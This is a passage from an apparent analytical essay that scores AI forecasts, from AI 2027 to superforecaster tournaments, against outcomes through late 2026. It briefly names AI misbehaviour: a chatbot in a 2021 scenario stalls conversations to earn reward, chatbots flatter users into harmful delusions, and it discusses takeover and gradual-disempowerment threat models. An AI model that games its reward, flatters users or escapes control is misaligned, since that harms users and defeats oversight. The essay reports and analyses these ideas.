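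Narayanan and Kapoor also say that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, because the two sides have different accounts of how technology changes society and mixing them may lead to contradictions. If they are wrong, they expect to be "wrong wholesale". They consider their position already moderate, since they expect AI to affect jobs about as much as the bolder economists do.

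This is only partly convincing. A person can't consistently believe both accounts, but can give one a 70% chance and the other 30%, and prepare for either. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Someone could consistently agree with them that companies will adopt AI slowly and still doubt their claim that controlling it is not particularly hard, which would put that person between the two camps.

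### Do the two camps share their premises?

People who compare accelerationists with catastrophists often say that both assume AI will be the decisive force in the future, that its abilities will quickly turn into power over the world, and that there will be one main turning point. Some pairs of opponents do share these assumptions, but others agree on them much less.

| | AI decides the future | Ability quickly becomes power | One main turning point |
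|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Together with markets and other technology | Only where governments allow it | No, steady growth |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes, once it is superhuman | Yes, with no second chance |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yes, together with rivalry between the US and China | Yes, within a few years | Yes, one company's decision |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No, institutions also shape it | No | No |

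Andreessen fits the pattern badly. The manifesto has a line about an approaching "intelligence takeoff", but most of it describes markets and invention as a machine that "spirals continuously upward". In another 2023 essay, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, Andreessen argued that AI can't put most people out of work because regulation already makes it illegal in most of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view of such obstacles, except that they think some are useful. Andreessen also calls the idea that AI could decide to kill people a category error, and treats AI as a tool that its owners control.

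The catastrophists have much in common with the optimists who run AI companies. Altman has said that OpenAI is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and a "glorious future", but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic shared many of the catastrophists' fears when they set up their companies. The two groups' agreement that superintelligence is near is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

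The two endings of *AI 2027* are the clearest example of shared premises, since Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the hopeful one to start from "roughly the same premises" as the disastrous one. If an AI that was a brilliant researcher still needed decades to change the world outside the computer, because factories, permits and laboratory experiments take time, both endings would be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be weakened less, because it doesn't need the disaster to come soon, though slower change would give people more time to notice mistakes. Andreessen would have to retract almost nothing and could blame regulators for the delay.

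### Futures without a turning point

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes another way people could lose control, in which no AI rebels or suddenly seizes power. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work at a lower price, governments and companies need people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore people whose taxes they don't need. Richer companies can then lobby for rules that help them replace more workers. No single step looks like a disaster, but people may end up with too little influence to reverse the process.

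In this future, AI could spread as gradually as electricity did and mostly do as its owners ask, as Andreessen expects, and still leave humanity powerless, as the catastrophists fear. The argument's weakest assumption is that AI will replace people almost everywhere. If people keep a large share of the work, they keep their bargaining power. Voters could also act before they lose their influence, though each step towards losing it may look too small to fight over. A fall in workers' share of national income would be an early warning, but that share can fall for other reasons.

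The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the idea of a single turning point more thoroughly. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he writes that Kokotajlo's team and proponents of the normal-technology view mainly disagree about how fast AI will change the world and whether it will have dangerous aims of its own. He builds on a 2010 essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who joked that the "Singularity", the moment when technology outruns human understanding, had already happened during the Industrial Revolution. Farrell thinks it has been happening slowly for two centuries. Markets and bureaucracies already process information on a scale that nobody can follow, and they can ruin people without anyone intending it. He groups language models with them and asks how these models will change relations between people.

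Farrell's approach raises questions that the main camps tend to skip, such as who gains and who loses along the way. But it doesn't rule out what the catastrophists fear, because markets and bureaucracies need people to run them and a superintelligent machine might not.

### Two critics in late 2026

The philosopher Williams counts himself among the sceptics but thinks the alarmed camp is right about the direction of events. He lists three claims that he calls the superintelligence perspective: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems that surpass people at nearly every mental task, and those systems will then transform the world very quickly. He thinks the best objections apply only to the speed and scale of each step.

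That is a fair reading of the evidence on what AI can do. But none of the three claims is about whether the transformation ends well, so if they prove right, that supports Altman as much as Yudkowsky. The direction of change is also the easiest part to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid progress in AI too. They disagree with *AI 2027* mostly about speed and obstacles, and whether the transformation takes five years or fifty would change nearly every decision.

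Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes nearly the opposite case. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares AI forecasts with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that used a computer model to warn of overpopulation and collapse. In each case, the forecasters extended an exponential curve until it reached catastrophe, and their charts made the result look scientific. Recht is unimpressed when such forecasts come true, because companies are spending trillions of dollars to build what the forecasters describe, so he calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts".

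The comparison with the 1970s has a weakness that follows from Recht's own argument. When metals became scarce, buyers and miners had good reasons to push prices back down, whereas AI companies have good reasons to keep their curve going up. A forecast that copies the plans of rich companies may take little effort and still be right about what they will build.

His explanation also accounts for AI's abilities better than it accounts for the disaster. No company plans the race ending, in which its own AI kills its staff along with everyone else. Recht says the technologists want their machine to rule the Earth, even if it kills everyone or keeps people as pets, but people can want to build superintelligence without wanting to die. Their plans therefore don't show whether Yudkowsky is right about what would happen if they built it.

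### Why the same quiet year counts differently for each camp

Suppose a catastrophist thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2026 and a 90% chance that it causes a disaster if it comes. That makes a 9% chance of disaster by then. If 2026 ends without one, the evidence favours a forecaster who thought disaster impossible over the catastrophist by a factor of only 1.1. If the catastrophist had instead put the chance of superintelligence at 60%, the chance of disaster would have been 54% and the factor 2.2. A catastrophist who had said disaster was certain in 2026 would be proved wrong.

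The book by Yudkowsky and Soares is even harder to score, because its forecast is conditional and has no date. Years without a catastrophe can't refute it until somebody builds a superintelligence. A superintelligence that existed for many years without doing serious harm would be strong evidence against their forecast. In the example above, it would count against the first catastrophist by a factor of ten.

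If the catastrophists who predict human extinction are right, nobody will be left to check their forecast. Anyone looking back will see that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or very large. People could study smaller disasters caused by AI, but those might not show whether a superintelligence could be kept under control.

Accelerationists promise cures, cheaper goods and faster growth, and people can check whether these arrive. They also claim that delaying AI kills people, but nobody can count how many people an AI that was never built would have saved. If their promises fail, accelerationists can blame regulation, just as catastrophists can say after a decade without catastrophe that their warnings made companies careful.

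Narayanan and Kapoor take more of a risk in one respect, since a sudden transformation of the economy would refute them within a few years. But they limit their risk by declining to describe 2035 or 2045 and by calling their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A slow decade would therefore fit their view whether or not their reasons were correct, and it would also fit the view of a catastrophist who expected superintelligence in 2045.

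The camps disagree about what would count as a disaster. An effective accelerationist might celebrate an event that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to prevent. A commenter on the *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scorecard pointed out that some people would welcome a future in which AIs replace humans and settle the stars, while others would call it doom. Many people, including Yudkowsky, would consider even the futures that Hanson likes catastrophic.

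Forecasts about computing power, AI capabilities and how soon companies will use AI are much easier to score than forecasts of the final outcome. They can show who understands the technology, but they are weak evidence about how AI will turn out. Yudkowsky could be right about the danger even if he is wrong about desktop computers, and Kokotajlo could be right about every new model until 2030 and still be wrong about the outcome. Better evidence on the danger would be whether engineers can reliably make AIs do what the engineers intend, including when the AIs are much more capable than the people checking them.

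## Forecasts of what AI would be able to do, checked against the record

Since 2022, organisers of tournaments and surveys have asked superforecasters, AI researchers and people worried about AI to forecast what it would be able to do by particular dates. Many of those forecasts can now be scored. Most were too low, and on several questions people who disagreed about almost everything else made the same mistake.

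### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts of threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its organisers also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The 169 participants were either specialists in one of the threats or superforecasters. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century. They deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

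Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of argument hardly moved either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who trust each other should end up closer together as they exchange evidence, but these two groups did not.

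Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced no risk of embarrassment for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk. But evidence can seldom settle arguments about 2100, so some of the participants' stubbornness may have been reasonable.

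By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI advances that occurred. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
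|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts' forecasts were closer every time. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6/2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence for the experts. The four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all of them.

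The same forecasters were much too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Both groups again missed in the same direction, but here the experts missed by more. So forecasts of faster progress than the superforecasters expected were not always more accurate.

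Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

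The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of the distant future deserved more trust, but all the correlations between participants' accuracy and their worry about catastrophe by 2100 were close to zero. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so this is a weak test of who understands AI. Even so, the result means that the surprise at the Olympiad is not by itself evidence for the catastrophists' view.

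The next large batch of questions falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

People who already believed in rapid progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast where the technology would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

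| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
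| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was low because several respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway.

Part of the error on revenue came from the starting figure, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that base. It grew almost fivefold, so even people unusually ready to believe in AI underestimated its sales.

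Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who did not. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, describes the panel in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, joined it that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared his own and other people's answers with the results.

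| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

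An AI's time horizon here is the length of the tasks it can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

The FrontierMath row looks odd beside the AI Digest survey. Around the start of 2025, the survey's respondents forecast 40% for the end of that year. More than half a year later, with more evidence, most of the panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026.

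Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. That was reasonable, but progress stayed fast and then sped up further, so the forecasts were too low.

Forecasters' other habit was to assume that progress comes in equal steps. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, reaching 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and then adds two points every six months expects only 10% by then. Scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, but a small early gain may be the start of a very large one.

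Todd thinks company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too high, and only slightly. Someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, may also have been too high. This is one forecaster's account, written in October 2026 after several months of rapid gains, but the benchmark results were so far from the forecasts that another writer would have drawn much the same conclusion from them.

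The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several AI systems that now match superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions.

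### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium problems, for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch in Quanta Magazine. Another language model settled a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. In October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, solving problems across mathematics. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counts 722, while Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,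 refers to 372. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Researchers with a median of 2054 may still have thought 2026 possible, since someone can put a 10% chance on the next two years and have a median three decades away. Todd's estimate was low too. He gave a 7% chance that AI would do this by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, predicting it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

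Todd had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas were different skills, and that AI might master the first long before the second. Many optimists and pessimists seem to have assumed the same. The gap was about 14 months, from Olympiad gold in July 2025 to Navier–Stokes in September 2026.

Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, thought a sudden takeover by AI implausible. They expected to see warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and solving Millennium problems, and said that would be the time to panic. Aaronson now complains that some people, when they see the sign they asked for, name another.

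Aaronson also wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. The 2024 survey's forecasts of what AI could do were off by nearly three decades, but that error doesn't show how much difference the ability makes outside mathematics.

### How AI 2027 kept pace

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has graded its own work more often than most forecasters do. The scenario, published in April 2025, deliberately depicted fast progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was roughly an 80% chance of slower progress.

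In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
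| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group then used the percentage to correct the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI takes over nearly all programming at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 1.75 ÷ 0.65, or about 2.7 years, which moves the date to the end of 2027. At 75%, it would take about 2.3 years, which moves the date to the middle of that year. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the pace changed.

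The 65% also partly reflects a choice to average across categories of prediction. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. One category, the speed-up that AI gives to the software side of AI research, pulled the average down sharply because it had reached only 17% of its predicted progress. In an exchange about this on the blog Second Thoughts, the scenario's authors replied that they had overestimated the initial speed-up, but that it was rising about as steeply as they had expected, from a lower level.

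By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. Revenue was higher than forecast. Todd notes that the scenario gave its largest company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario did worse on politics and security. It has China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened, and it assumes better security against intruders than the leading American companies had yet achieved. Its largest error was about public opinion. In the poll chosen as a measure, Americans were no more likely than before to name AI as the country's most important problem.

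The forecasters' dates for the automation of programming moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August he chose November 2027, while Eli Lifland chose January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take until after October 2070.

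In August, Kokotajlo took some comfort from getting nearly the same date with three methods, which respectively extended trends in time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. But he had picked the settings for all three, and the authors admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The inputs were also uncertain, with estimates of how much AI sped up programming ranging from 1.04 times in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

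Then in November METR published the report on Anthropic, which found that progress was nearly twice as fast as before. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They combined many test scores into one index, which had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and rose by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

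METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, or about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the scenario does not reach this level until about five months later. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given it a chance of under 4%.

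The best-known fast scenario proved more accurate than its team's later forecasts, which were too cautious because the team had lowered them to match a slow 2025.

How much worse depends heavily on METR's figure. If progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, which METR would not have found surprising, attributing the same 80% of the speedup to AI would put its contribution at 1.24 times, and the five-month lead would probably vanish. The evidence for what caused the speedup is much weaker than the evidence that it happened. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause. The figure also covers only one company.

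### A forecast that both teams of authors shared

In July 2025, people from the *AI 2027* team and the normal-technology side met for a two-day workshop and tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what the two teams agreed on.

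They expected that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They defined it as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but more cheaply. They thought the world of early 2029 would probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most things, and that AI would not be able to make scientific discoveries on its own. They also thought AI might reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight.

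*AI 2027* gives a date that its team signed up to "only barely". Their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than at publication. A median of 2030 implies a fair chance of 2028, so by Kokotajlo's own estimate the forecast had a large probability of failing.

The forecast about science is for early 2029, but a forecast that something will remain impossible can fail early. Whether this one already has depends on its wording. Mathematics is not an experimental science, and nobody has shown an AI running its own laboratory programme. The word "independently" is also open to argument, because people at OpenAI chose the Navier–Stokes problem and directed the agents, and Alpöge was working alongside Claude. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) raises troubling questions about how the company did it, and mathematicians still argue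 over who deserves the credit.

Those points make the failure smaller but don't remove it. The October papers contained ideas that human mathematicians did not yet understand, which is hard to reconcile with the view of AI as a mere assistant. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics even protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." If asked in November 2025, either team would probably have said that a solution to a Millennium problem found by thousands of AI agents would count against them, and such a solution came ten months later.

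The November 2026 update to *AI 2027* abandons the shared date and unanimously forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such AI is very close to what the joint statement called strong AGI.

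Narayanan has held to his view by putting less weight on what AI cannot do. In a note about a chart of how much research work Anthropic hands to its models, he writes that AI agents showed weak creativity and judgement in his team's tests on open-ended research, but that AI may overcome these weaknesses soon. He predicts that even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, nothing would change abruptly, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to define and hand over. He says he has predicted this for some time, and it fits his older argument that adoption sets the pace of change. Further AI breakthroughs in mathematics would therefore do little to test his view, since its main claim is now about organisations.

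### Why the boldest were often nearest

During 2025 AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* had forecast and faster than superforecasters had expected, so an average of the two would have been fairly accurate. In 2026 superforecasters, AI researchers, Todd and both teams behind the joint statement all underestimated what AI would achieve in mathematics, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped. The closest forecasts were ones the others had thought extravagant, such as Schmidt's and, on revenue and the pace of research, those in *AI 2027*.

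This fits poorly with Tetlock's finding that experts with one big idea forecast worse than those with many. The bold AI forecasters often relied on one idea, that the existing trend would continue. Others had good reasons to expect progress to slow, such as the difficulty of a benchmark or the difference between exam questions and real insight, and they lowered their forecasts each time. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that simply extended the trend, on questions ranging from AI to renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

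But Dupree and West extended a trend in 1972, and their forecast of American energy use was almost twice the true figure. Extending a trend works until the trend breaks, and the method can't predict when that will happen. The date on which forecasts are checked matters as much here as it did for Simon and Ehrlich. In February 2026, the boldest AI forecasters appeared to have predicted somewhat too much progress, and people who had given later dates appeared to have done about as well. By November, nearly everyone's forecasts looked too slow.

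Some cautious forecasters now expect faster progress. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had argued that models were becoming impressive as fast as those who expected rapid progress predicted, but useful only as fast as the doubters did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that after the METR study Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remain sceptical.

The boldest forecasters predict a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If none exists by then, and companies have not deliberately held back, the prediction will count as an overestimate, like the SWE-bench forecasts for 2025.

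## Forecasts of what AI would do to work and society, checked against the record

Extending the trend worked well for forecasting what AI would be able to do, but less well for forecasting its effects, because those depended on what hospitals, companies and users chose to do with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, tried to forecast both in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

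### The 2021 essay about 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a short history of 2022, then wrote one for 2023 as if the first had happened, and continued this way up to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, but much of the technology arrived roughly on time. In the essay, by 2025 developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. They do this with "bureaucracies", groups of AI programs that call on one another, much like what developers now call agents.

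| In the essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 | It cost more than $100 million |
| The US and China fight over chips in 2024, with export controls | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | The shortage got worse, and most of the factories were late |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | They did |
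| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Billions, by Kokotajlo's own estimate |
| Propaganda and censorship by AI divide the internet into four political territories | They did not |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were unclear or partly right, and seven were wrong, five of them about 2024. That is still a far better record than Kurzweil's or Kaku's, though they were looking much further ahead.

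In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, the main proponents of the normal-technology view, called the forecasts of the technology in Kokotajlo's essay "eerily accurate". They said its forecasts of social effects did not even point in the right direction overall, and that Kokotajlo had conceded this to one of them on a podcast.

He conceded less in a later interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Asked about the propaganda, he said he had "basically missed this", but he denied having exaggerated AI's spread through society. He seems to be right, since the essay had expected no visible effect on world economic growth by 2026 and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict is therefore too sweeping, although the essay did forecast AI's effect on politics badly.

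Kokotajlo's political forecast also extended a trend. In 2021 he thought technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he expected them to do it more effectively with AI while their opponents built a separate internet. Then the companies largely stopped, and some began to support Donald Trump. The trend towards larger models continued because companies kept paying for it, but the political trend depended on what executives thought would be popular, and they changed their minds within a few years.

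Kokotajlo also suggested that the propaganda might be as bad as he had predicted without anyone noticing, since people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He may be right about the amount of propaganda, but people would have noticed if the internet had split into the four territories he forecast.

### Harms that stayed small and harms that surprised people

Many forecasters besides Kokotajlo said that AI would soon disrupt elections. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this had not happened. That was before the American midterm elections of November 2026, so their judgement covers only the first few years of cheap AI text and video.

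Collier suggested two reasons. People seldom change their core political beliefs, whoever tries to persuade them, and companies have found it harder than expected to give a chatbot a political slant. In one clumsy case in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent about a day answering unrelated questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Kokotajlo replied that a competent manipulator would train a chatbot to have only a slight slant, which outsiders would struggle to detect. His point weakens the evidence that nobody has tried this, but it doesn't show that anybody has.

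According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the harmful effects of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. In some cases, sycophancy has been linked to delusions that the press calls "AI psychosis".

Here Kokotajlo was partly an exception. In his essay, many people treat chatbots as friends by 2026, and one chatbot learns to stall because its makers rewarded it for long conversations, though they notice and quickly fix it. He told Collier that he had not foreseen users posting their strange conversations online and later models learning from them.

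In the invented town of 100,000 people, the two camps argued for ten years about the headcount and missed the weekend visitors. The argument over whether AI would be a miracle, a catastrophe or a bubble similarly drew attention away from smaller problems. For example, a chatbot that agrees too readily with a lonely person can do harm without superhuman ability or any change in economic growth.

### Radiologists and digital workers

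In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said "People should stop training radiologists now" because he thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them. Prospect reported that by June 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the advice.

His advice combined a forecast of what AI could do with a forecast about jobs, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Suppose an AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan. If doctors order the same number of scans, the hospital needs half as many radiologists. If scans become quicker and cheaper and doctors order twice as many, it needs as many as before. It may need more if the radiologists also have to check the AI, talk to patients and perform procedures.

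One hospital can't show how many radiologists a country needs, and the Mayo Clinic might have hired even more of them without AI. But it is a good test of the common excuse that a forecast failed because employers were too slow to adopt the technology, since the clinic adopted AI eagerly and still hired radiologists.

Forecasts from AI companies had a similar problem with timing. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. A year later, Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened outside programming. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent tried for fourteen minutes to choose an item from a menu on a property website and failed.

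Newport's verdict is fair for 2025, though Altman had hedged with "may". It is a weaker guide to what followed, because Newport thought nobody yet knew how to build such digital workers, and the tools then improved quickly. His objection to forecasts like Sal Khan's is stronger. Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, wrote that AI would displace workers "at a scale many people don't yet realize". He gave neither a number nor a date, so no employment figure could prove him wrong. Tinworth (2026) noted in *We can’t predict our AI future, we can only live it* that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's warning that this wave of automation differed from every earlier one was also spreading widely in February 2026.

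National output is a poor test too, because even a large change in one occupation would barely affect it. Suppose programmers produce 3% of a country's output and AI lets them produce 30% more over three years. Total output would end up 0.9% higher, adding about 0.3 percentage points to growth each year. Growth often varies by more than that for other reasons. Finding out what AI has done so far therefore means looking at particular kinds of work, and researchers have studied programming most closely.

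### Did AI make programmers faster?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Both the programmers and outside experts expected AI to make the work faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

On average, the programmers finished the trial believing that AI had made them roughly 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. They overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

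METR began a larger trial that August and reported the results in February (METR 2026). Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial had lost the people and the tasks that AI helped most. Many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

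Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time needed by 5% for eight of them and by 80% for the other two. The average saving is 20%. If she keeps those two out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

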